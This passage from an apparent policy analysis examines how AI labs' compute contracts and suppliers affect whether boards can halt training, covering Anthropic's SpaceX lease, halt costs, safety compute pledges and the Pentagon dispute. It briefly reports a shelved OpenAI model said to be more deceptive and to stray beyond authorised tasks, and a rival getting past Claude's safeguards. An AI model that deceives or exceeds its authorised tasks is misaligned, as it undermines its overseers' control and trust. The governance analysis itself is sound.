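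Both estimates assume that Anthropic buys no more from its other suppliers than it has committed to buy. If it bought more from them, SpaceX's share would be lower.

Replacement compute would arrive after the notice period ended. Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If it ordered replacements on the day SpaceX gave notice, it would still wait 9 to 15 months after losing the SpaceX machines. Capacity already on order would fill part of the gap, and Anthropic already plans to use it to replace expensive short-term compute. But about a quarter of Anthropic's total commitments, $213.8 billion, depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or can still end early. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that sum by the end of September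 2027, so most of this capacity would come too late.

The money from the share sale would cover about 26 months of the rent owed to SpaceX, but it can't create spare machines. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering and slower service. That estimate was for the May contract, which was about two-fifths the size of the present one. If the cost grew in proportion to the contract, it would now be $7 billion to $12 billion.

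If Anthropic lost 35 per cent of its compute, customers might hardly notice at first. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on research. If research takes two-thirds of the compute, Anthropic could maintain service for every customer by cutting research by just over half, but it might then lose its place at the frontier.

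### Which decisions could a threat change?

A supplier's threat to withdraw compute is weaker when Anthropic has decided to use less of it. If the trust's directors ordered a halt to a large training run, Anthropic could manage without some of SpaceX's machines. But the directors might hesitate to order a temporary halt if they expected SpaceX to rent the idle machines to a rival, because Anthropic might not get them back.

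The threat would work better when Anthropic still wanted to use the machines. Musk could, for example, object to a product that competed with Grok, to public criticism of SpaceX's safety record, or to Anthropic's support for a law he opposed. Managers could drop any of these without consulting the board, so the trust might never learn that a supplier had influenced the decision. No published evidence shows that this has happened.

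Suppliers' demonstrated influence on Anthropic is commercial. Musk says that SpaceX asked for the short lease and that he questioned Anthropic's leaders before agreeing to it. Google and Amazon obtained conditions on their funding. Nobody has shown that a supplier chose one of Anthropic's directors, weakened a safety rule or held back a model. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of independence, because Anthropic redacted much of its contracts and a director who quietly dropped a proposal would leave no record.

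SpaceX's growing dependence may already have helped Anthropic. Under the June terms, either company could have left by November. The October terms keep SpaceX supplying Anthropic until at least April. It isn't clear which company asked for the change, since a longer minimum term also guarantees SpaceX's income.

### Does having many suppliers protect Anthropic?

Anthropic can run its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its own software assigns each piece of work to a chip and a cloud. Forlini reports that the company spent years building this system, partly to reduce its dependence on any one supplier.

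The benefit is easy to see in a simple case. A lab with a single supplier loses everything if that supplier leaves, but a lab with five equal suppliers loses 20 per cent. The lab with five will suffer disruptions more often, though. If each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 per cent

Frequent small losses of compute annoy managers, but a board that wants to resist pressure is better off with them, because no supplier can threaten to withdraw more than the fifth it provides.

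Anthropic relies on some suppliers more than others, and several of them are linked through Google. By the figures above, SpaceX provides far more than a fifth of Anthropic's compute. Google provides cloud computing directly, designed the TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom's financing, and shares the risk on data centres run by Fluidstack. A dispute with Google could therefore affect three apparently separate sources of compute.

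A shortage also makes it harder for Anthropic to replace one supplier with another. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so it has little spare capacity. Work that runs on SpaceX's Nvidia GPUs would move most easily to other Nvidia GPUs, which every other lab also wants.

Anthropic has started leasing chips directly and placing them in dedicated buildings that partners run for it, so that it relies less on its competitors. It calls this approach Anthropic Direct. It commits to the building first and chooses the chips later. The first site opened in 2026. In Hart and Moore's terms, a lease is weaker than ownership but stronger than an ordinary cloud contract, because Anthropic can exclude others from the machines until the lease ends. Anthropic still needs chip makers to supply the machines and lenders to pay for them.

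Smaller providers may not be able to deliver. Anthropic's yearly commitment to Nscale is about 23 times Nscale's revenue, and Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find the financing. Another $34.9 billion of compute from Lambda depends on Lambda securing a lease on a building. Nvidia was due to put $1.0 billion into Nscale in mid-November, but as of 5 December Cape Fear Advisors had found no confirmation of the investment. Musk has predicted that most neoclouds will fail or merge, though he rents out competing capacity and so has an interest in saying this. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, takes a milder view in Lauricella's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, saying that Anthropic's range of suppliers gives it "some cushion, but not unlimited cushion".

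If the neoclouds fail, Anthropic will depend more on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which compete with it. The trust's directors would have the most leverage before that happens, while SpaceX still needs Anthropic's rent. They could press for 12 to 18 months' notice, which is how long Anthropic needs to replace the machines. SpaceX might refuse or charge heavily for it, since Musk wanted the short term so he could take the compute back.

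## Can a board stop work on compute the lab must pay for anyway?

A board can usually afford to stop a training run on chips the lab must still pay for, because in a shortage the lab can put the chips to other uses. Stopping sales to customers would cost far more, though Anthropic has enough cash to survive three months of it. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle to a short halt than the size of the contracts suggests. The bigger obstacles are that managers make most of the relevant decisions and that rival labs would carry on.

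### Paying for machines that nobody uses

A take-or-pay commitment obliges the buyer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. *Take-or-Pay vs Purchase Commitment* (Sean, 2026) explains that billing for a block of chips starts once the supplier delivers them. Suppliers want these terms because reliable income makes it easier to borrow. Labs accept them to get a lower price and a guaranteed supply.

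Some contracts set a minimum amount of spending instead of reserving particular machines. If the lab spends less, it pays the difference, called a true-up. A lab that promised to spend $10 billion and used only $7 billion of compute would owe another $3 billion and get no compute for it. But if the minimum covered several years, a lab that stopped for three months could make up the spending later and owe no true-up. It isn't clear how often Anthropic's true-ups are due.

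A take-or-pay contract makes a halt harder to justify inside the lab, because stopping saves almost nothing and managers can argue that the chips might as well run. It also gives the supplier less reason to object, because the lab pays the same amount whether or not it uses the machines, unlike under hourly billing. Google is a partial exception, since it owns shares in Anthropic and can tie some of its funding to Anthropic's revenue.

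### What have Anthropic and OpenAI signed?

Anthropic had signed about $895.4 billion of commitments by 2 November 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to an amended prospectus cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About $213.8 billion of this is conditional or can end early. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion of the total in the year from October 2026, of which only $4.3 billion is conditional or can end early.

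The totals rose slightly in the next amendment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion by 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the same year. About half is due by the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) adds that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed value.

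Subtracting the conditional group from $895.4 billion leaves $681.6 billion, but Anthropic could avoid paying some of that too. Either side can end the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice from early 2027, and those contracts seem to fall outside the conditional group. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, so six weeks of payments would equal the group's total for the whole year, $4.3 billion.

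Anthropic's firmest commitments are to three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. Anthropic can end these contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, and it can cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. The reported grounds do not include a safety decision by Anthropic's own board.

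OpenAI is private and has published no comparable filing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Subtracting Anthropic's minimum from Amazon's total for the two labs leaves $138 billion for OpenAI's contracts with Amazon. The tracker counts "up to" contracts at their maximum value, so OpenAI may owe less.

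| | Anthropic's filing, 2 November | Anthropic, by AIStockWire's count | OpenAI, by AIStockWire's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $895.4 billion | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Binding | Up to $681.6 billion | $441.7 billion | None marked as non-cancellable |
| Conditional or cancellable | $213.8 billion | $218 billion, in part | Mostly undisclosed |
| Due in the year from October 2026 | $69.8 billion | No figure | No figure |

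The filing and the tracker categorize contracts differently, so they can't be compared line by line. The missing entries for OpenAI matter more, because without them outsiders can't tell whether a halt would leave the company with a small bill or an enormous one, though its directors presumably know what they could cancel.

OpenAI also plans to spend more than it has signed for. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company gave investors a figure of $856 billion in July, up from $600 billion in February. In the same July presentation, OpenAI projected that it would use up $278 billion of cash. A board can cut planned spending without breaking a contract, but a company that expects to need so much outside money has to worry about how investors would react to a halt.

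### What would a three-month halt cost?

If Anthropic's payments fell evenly over the year, a quarter of them would be

$69.8 billion ÷ 4 ≈ $17.5 billion

That is slightly more than Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when its compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion. The first few months will probably cost less than the average, because capacity is still arriving.

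Halting would cost Anthropic whatever it would have gained by carrying on. That excludes the $17.5 billion, which Anthropic would owe either way. The next table uses the third quarter's revenue and leaves out salaries and other costs.

| $ billion over three months | No halt | New training stops | Training and sales stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 17.0 | 0 |
| Compute payments | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
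| Revenue minus payments | −0.5 | −0.5 | −17.5 |

Stopping new training doesn't immediately affect revenue, because customers pay to use existing models. Stopping sales as well would cost about $17 billion.

Anthropic could pay that. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its share sale then raised about $91.6 billion before fees, up from the $81.3 billion first reported because the underwriters used an option to buy extra shares (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26.0 billion for non-voting shares. Three months without revenue would use around 7 per cent of the combined total of about $249.5 billion. New shareholders who dislike a halt can sell their shares, but they can't take their money back from the company.

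The lasting damage from a halt would come from customers who left. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If a fifth of revenue never came back after a halt, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion every quarter. After five quarters, the total would equal the revenue lost during the halt itself.

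A training halt could have a similar effect if it lasted long enough for other labs' models to become clearly better. Anthropic's payments also rise steeply. It expected to pay $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, so the average after the first year is

($447.5 billion − $69.8 billion) ÷ 3.25 years ≈ $116 billion a year

Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so sales have to grow by roughly 70 per cent to cover compute alone. Three months without new training probably wouldn't prevent that growth, but a year or two might. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible. That leaves some room for a slower year, although the company has signed most of its biggest contracts since then.

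### Using the idle chips

Chips that stop training one model can do other work. Anthropic has more demand than its compute can serve, so it could use some of the chips to serve more customers, which might briefly raise revenue. It could also use them to test existing models or do safety research. Neither use would work as well if the board had stopped training because the models already on sale were dangerous.

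The lab could also rent the machines out. According to Cape Fear Advisors, builders have disclosed that contracts lasting three to six months pay about $40 million a year per megawatt, compared with $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. If a lab had a gigawatt on a five-year contract and didn't need it for three months, it would still owe between $2.4 billion and $4.7 billion. At the short-term price, it could rent the whole gigawatt out for about $10 billion. If it found tenants for only half the machines, at half the price, it would get about $2.5 billion.

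Such a deal might not be possible. A cloud company may forbid its customers to sublet, and few tenants could use so much compute at short notice. The most likely tenants are other frontier labs. Renting them the chips from a halted run would recover the money but speed up a rival's work, which is a bigger problem for a board that cares about the mission. A board that refused would have to count the lost rent as part of the cost of its decision.

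Scarcity therefore makes a training halt cheaper for the lab. In a glut, the lab would still owe its suppliers under the old contracts, but the chips freed by the halt would earn little, and the lab wouldn't need them to serve existing customers.

### Who can order a halt?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides on releases under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the model and recommends safeguards. The nonprofit Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 lets the committee do so even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

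The committee has some independence from the business. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the commercial board but can't vote there. But many of the nonprofit's other directors sit on both boards, and Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the prospect of profit could sway them.

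The committee's reported power covers releases. It is less clear whether it could stop a training run or stop OpenAI from using an unreleased model in its own research. Halting a release also comes late, because the lab has by then used the compute and perhaps promised the model to customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, some of which make the release inevitable. The nonprofit could go further by replacing the commercial company's directors, but that would take longer and start a much larger fight.

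Anthropic's board can order a halt under its general authority over the company, and it could dismiss a chief executive who refused to comply. But it has no explicit mandate over particular releases, so the directors would have to learn about a dangerous model in time and choose to intervene.

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds that trigger extra precautions. The company warned in its 2 November filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. On 10 November it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Rijo describes the consequence as extra safety rules. These don't automatically halt work, and someone still has to decide whether they are good enough.

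### Two delays in 2026

OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. It isn't clear whether the Safety and Security Committee took part in the decision or managers made it alone.

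The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra isn't public, but it was probably modest compared with OpenAI's sales. OpenAI kept selling its earlier models and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company told investors that its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, or about $4 billion a month, at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report cited by Cape Fear Advisors. If the shelved model would have raised sales by 5 per cent, each month of delay cost about $200 million. OpenAI had also used compute to train the shelved model, though some of that work may have helped with the successor.

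Anthropic stopped at an earlier stage. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects from work on advancing its models.

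Customers kept access to the models already on sale, but *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed some product launches, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model, also to guard against theft. This may be the same delay that Amodei described or a separate one.

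Six weeks of Anthropic's compute payments come to about $8 billion, but the company could use most of the machines for something else. Investors don't seem to have minded the pause, as the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's trading is weak evidence, though, and shareholders might react differently to a year-long delay.

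Both delays suggest that a lab can stop valuable work while its compute bills continue, but they don't show whether a board can force it to stop. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay himself, and OpenAI's safety chief publicly defended its decision, so in neither case did directors overrule a chief executive who wanted to go ahead. A halt imposed on unwilling managers would be more like the firing of Altman in 2023, when the board also had to worry about whether staff would leave.

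### Can a lab slow down alone?

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier labs said publicly that progress was too fast. Dario Amodei wrote that the industry had to slow down, Altman agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but wanted to work out the details. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders' position is that none of them can slow down alone.

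Any lab can slow its own work, as Anthropic then did, but not its rivals'. If a lab is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for three months while the rival continues at the same speed, it restarts a month behind. The rival still reaches the dangerous level of capability on the same date as it would have without the pause. Amodei also argued that democracies feel they have to stay ahead of China, which limits how far their companies can slow down, even if they do so together. The loss is smaller if the lab has a long lead or uses the time for safety work that it later shares.

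Take-or-pay contracts can help a lab that halts work while its rivals continue. Under a five-year contract, no rival can take the machines during the halt, whether the lab uses them for safety research or leaves them idle. A lab that rents on short notice may lose idle machines to a rival, as Anthropic could lose those it rents from SpaceX.

Rosenbacke and colleagues see the contracts mainly as pressure to go faster. They argue that the companies can't slow down because so much capital depends on speed. The cost of a short halt doesn't support this argument, since Anthropic has the cash to cover it and its share price rose when it delayed training. Their argument is stronger for a long slowdown, because Anthropic doesn't yet have the sales to cover payments averaging $116 billion a year.

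Amodei proposes regulation as the answer to the problem of acting alone. In his November essay, he called for mandatory testing and for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He opposed stopping AI development altogether, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The people deciding whether that condition had been met would be the same people who would have to give up the work.

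### Who gets the chips?

A board can also slow a lab's most worrying work, rather than stop it, by limiting how much compute managers give it. Every frontier lab must divide its chips between serving customers, building more capable models and making models safer. That division largely determines how fast the lab's models advance and whether its safety staff can keep up. The board could set the division once a quarter without firing anyone or breaking a contract.

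OpenAI made a promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its compute over four years to Jan Leike's safety team for research on superalignment, the problem of how to control AI much more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for GPUs. OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its remaining members to other groups.

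The promise was also vague. According to Fortune's sources, nobody had made clear whether the team would get 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or a little at first and most of it at the end. OpenAI could have refused most of the team's requests in the first year and still said it would catch up later.

Even a kept promise would soon have meant much less, because it applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's compute then grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A fifth of what it had at the start of that period was, by the end,

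20 per cent ÷ 17 ≈ 1.2 per cent

of its total. If "secured" included machines that suppliers hadn't yet delivered in 2023, the share would be higher. A promise of 20 per cent of whatever the lab has in each quarter would have kept pace with its growth.

Anthropic's prospectus gives outsiders some idea of how the company divides its compute, though press accounts of the figures conflict. Downing reports a total compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Kahn reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research and development, a total of $12.1 billion. Downing's figure fits the quarterly results better. Compute cost about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, so Downing's total leaves $3.3 billion for the first. Kahn's total would leave $6.5 billion, which would mean that compute costs fell in the second quarter while sales more than doubled. If Downing's total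 and Kahn's figure for serving customers are both right, serving customers accounted for about 27 per cent of the compute bill.

Neither account separates safety research from work that makes models more capable. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Managers who wanted to report a high figure for safety could count a lot of ordinary development as safety research.

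Few people outside management can check how a lab divides its compute. Members of a safety team know how many chips they get but may not know the lab's total. Leike complained publicly only when he left. Investors can sue over false statements in Anthropic's prospectus, which makes its figures more reliable than a promise in a blog post, though results for the latest quarters are unaudited. OpenAI has no such filing. Aprill says it is hard to judge how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

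Outside evaluators may soon be better able to check whether a lab keeps its promises about compute. In September, Amodei and Altman committed their companies to giving evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. If that access included records of which teams used which chips, an evaluator could compare them with the lab's promises and report any shortfall to the board. The evaluator would need a promise precise enough to check, such as a minimum share of each quarter's chip-hours for safety research, and a definition of safety research that managers couldn't change afterwards.

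## Could a lab's promises be enforced through its supply of compute?

A supplier could in principle hold a lab to its promises by refusing to run work that breaks them, but no lab has disclosed a contract that allows this. Cloud companies can measure how much compute a customer uses, but they can't normally tell whether the customer ran a safety test. Several also own shares in the labs or compete with them, so a supplier with the power to enforce a lab's mission could use that power to harm a rival. The US government has more power over labs, and in 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without restricting its compute.

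### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is a good point of control. It is detectable, because large clusters of chips draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, whereas data and trained models are easy to copy. It is quantifiable, because operators can measure and report how much a customer uses. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps in making the chips.

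Sastry and colleagues wrote mainly about public policy, but they say decision-makers at AI companies could also use compute this way. They also warn that such controls could concentrate power, and that more efficient training or small but dangerous models could escape them.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose four roles for cloud companies and compare the companies to banks that check their customers for money laundering. They had government rules in mind, but a lab could use the same roles to support its own promises.

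| Role | What the cloud company does | How it could support a lab's promises |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Makes it harder for people who leave to take a trained model |
| Record keeper | Logs how much compute each customer uses | Shows whether a training run passed an agreed size |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and some of what they report | Confirms the figures that managers give the board |
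| Enforcer | Restricts or refuses compute | Withholds machines from a run the board hasn't approved |

Governments have adopted only part of this. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Other laws mainly use compute to decide which developers they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Both place the main duties on developers, not cloud companies.

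Labs and suppliers can write limits on compute into their own contracts without waiting for a law. OpenAI and Microsoft did something similar in October 2025, when they agreed on compute thresholds for systems that Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology.

### Making supply depend on a safety policy

Suppose a lab promises its cloud provider that it will test each model for certain dangers before training a larger one. The contract would include the lab's safety policy as of the day of signing, and managers could change it only with the board's consent. Before each large run, the lab would send the provider a certificate from an outside evaluator. If no certificate arrived, the provider would give the lab 30 days to supply one and then refuse to start the run, while still serving the lab's customers. A lab that kept breaking the policy would lose its place in the queue for new chips.

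The penalties should start small, because a supplier whose only penalty is to cut off all compute will probably never use it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) takes the same principle from Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Those communities matched the penalty to the seriousness of the offence and had quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.

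The evaluator would judge whether the lab had done the tests, and an arbitrator would settle any disagreement. The supplier couldn't judge this from its own records. Heim and colleagues think a cloud company can probably distinguish training from serving customers and measure the compute each takes, but it can't confirm that a particular test took place without seeing the lab's code and data. The evaluator would therefore need access inside the lab, which Amodei and Altman promised in September. A lab that uses several clouds would also have to let the evaluator add up the records from all of them, since each supplier sees only its own part.

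The supplier's incentives depend on whether the lab must keep paying for machines the supplier withholds. Suppose the lab pays $100 million a month for them and the supplier could rent them to someone else for $80 million. If the lab must keep paying, the supplier earns $180 million and has a reason to find breaches. If the lab stops paying, the supplier loses $20 million and has a reason to overlook them. In a shortage, the machines might rent for more than $100 million, and then the supplier would gain from finding a breach in either case. The contract could remove this incentive by requiring the lab to keep paying and the supplier to give away what it earns from the new customer.

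A supplier could still allege a breach to slow a competitor or to get a better price. The danger is greatest if the supplier also decides what counts as a breach, as Musk seemed to intend when he reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" from Anthropic.

### Requiring outside approval for the largest training runs

Sastry and colleagues also list multiparty control as a possibility, in which nobody can start a risky training run alone. The contract would set a size limit above which a run needs approval from both the lab's managers and an independent body. The managers would describe the planned run, their security measures and the previous model's test results. The body could approve the run, refuse it, or approve only the first part and ask for new tests before the rest. If a run reached the limit without approval, the supplier's software would stop it, but the lab could still use the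 chips for smaller jobs.

The supplier can easily tell when a run is approaching the limit. At 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second each, 100,000 H100s would reach California's threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days.

The independent body could be Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Managers would then need its approval before a large run could go ahead. The supplier would have little room to abuse its role, because it would check only whether the approval existed, not whether the run was safe. Under a take-or-pay contract, it would also have little reason to ignore a missing approval.

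The lab's managers could also cheat by splitting the work into smaller runs or moving it to a supplier that had not signed the agreement. The limit would become less strict as training became more efficient. The body might delay a run for bad reasons, or one of its members might leak the lab's plans. The arrangement would also do little at Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI, where the same company owns the lab and its data centres.

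### Stopping suppliers from serving people who leave

A supplier could also promise not to help staff who walk out after a board decision. In the earlier bargaining example, this promise doubled the board's share during a shortage. The promise would take effect when the board notified the supplier that it had dismissed the chief executive or halted a project. For the next year, the supplier would not hire anyone who had left the lab since the notice, and it would provide only a small amount of compute to any company that employed more than, say, 20 of them. The board could lift these restrictions if it settled the dispute.

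A court or arbitrator would decide whether the supplier had broken its promise, using the supplier's customer records and the leavers' employment histories. Leavers might hide by working through a company that already had an account. Directors who had behaved badly could also abuse the promise to trap their staff, or managers could persuade the board to use it against a start-up that threatened the lab's sales. The small allowance would still let people who leave in protest set up an organisation to test models.

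Competition law is a serious obstacle. Microsoft, Amazon and Google compete with the labs for AI researchers. US authorities can prosecute rival employers for agreeing not to hire each other's staff, unless the agreement is reasonably necessary to a legitimate deal. In 2010 the Justice Department made Google, Apple and four other technology companies end agreements not to recruit from one another. California is stricter than most states, and in 2007 one of its appeal courts refused to enforce a broad no-hire clause in an ordinary consulting contract.

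The promise to refuse compute also carries legal risks. US courts usually judge an agreement between a supplier and a customer by its overall effect on competition. But if competing suppliers agreed to refuse the same people, a court might treat this as a group boycott, which is much harder to defend. A board needs promises from every supplier with spare machines, and each supplier it adds makes the promises look more like a boycott.

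A safer promise would let the supplier serve people who leave the lab but make them queue like any other new customer. In a shortage, the wait could delay a rebuilt project by many months without banning anyone from working.

### What if the supplier is a rival?

Amazon sells compute to Anthropic and trains competing models. It has also invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the problem on a call with White House officials on 11 June. The government restricted the model the next day. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision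 "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global.

Amazon may have acted only as a careful verifier, but it was also a rival, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. If a contract made Amazon the judge of Anthropic's safety, people would have the same doubts about each of its decisions.

One reply is to give that job to a neutral arbitrator. The arbitrator would have to act within days, because a lab could finish a training run while lawyers argued. Until the arbitrator ruled, the supplier could pause only the disputed run and deposit money to compensate the lab if the complaint proved false. The deposit would discourage false complaints but might also discourage honest ones.

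Another reply is to use publicly owned compute, which would remove the commercial rivalry. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, recommend that governments consider attaching conditions to its use. They found, however, that most existing schemes mainly serve researchers, and that badly designed ones could strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. The schemes are also small. Jupiter, a European public supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 chips that are each roughly as powerful as an H100. Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so Jupiter could have replaced about

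24,000 ÷ 1,190,000 ≈ 2 per cent

of them. A government that built enough for a frontier lab would also gain the power to cut the lab off, and governments have their own reasons to want a lab to break its promises.

### The Pentagon's attempt to remove Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon have always prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February 2026. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to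 make it supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and banned the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic rented most of its compute from Amazon and Google. If these companies had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic would have lost almost all its machines because of a dispute over two contract terms.

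The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower and excluded it only from contracts involving national security systems. Microsoft said its lawyers had concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that Google reached the same conclusion and that Amazon told customers they could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. SpaceX, another military contractor, began renting compute to Anthropic in May, after a court had suspended the government's measures.

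The cloud companies owned shares in Anthropic, which gave them a reason to read the rule narrowly. Their investment probably protected the lab in this case, but they might have acted differently if the formal letter had been as broad as Hegseth's announcement.

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and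 on 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it.

Anthropic kept its two limits in its terms, but the Pentagon could avoid them by using other companies' models. OpenAI made a defence deal within hours of the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic (Semafor, *Hours after Pentagon bans Anthropic, OpenAI strikes defense deal*). In September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The limits had been hard to enforce even before the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were purely contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use.

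Keeping the limits could have been expensive. Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and it feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the full ban took effect. But, as with the later training delay, its chief executive supported the decision, so the board didn't have to overrule him.

### The export controls of June 2026

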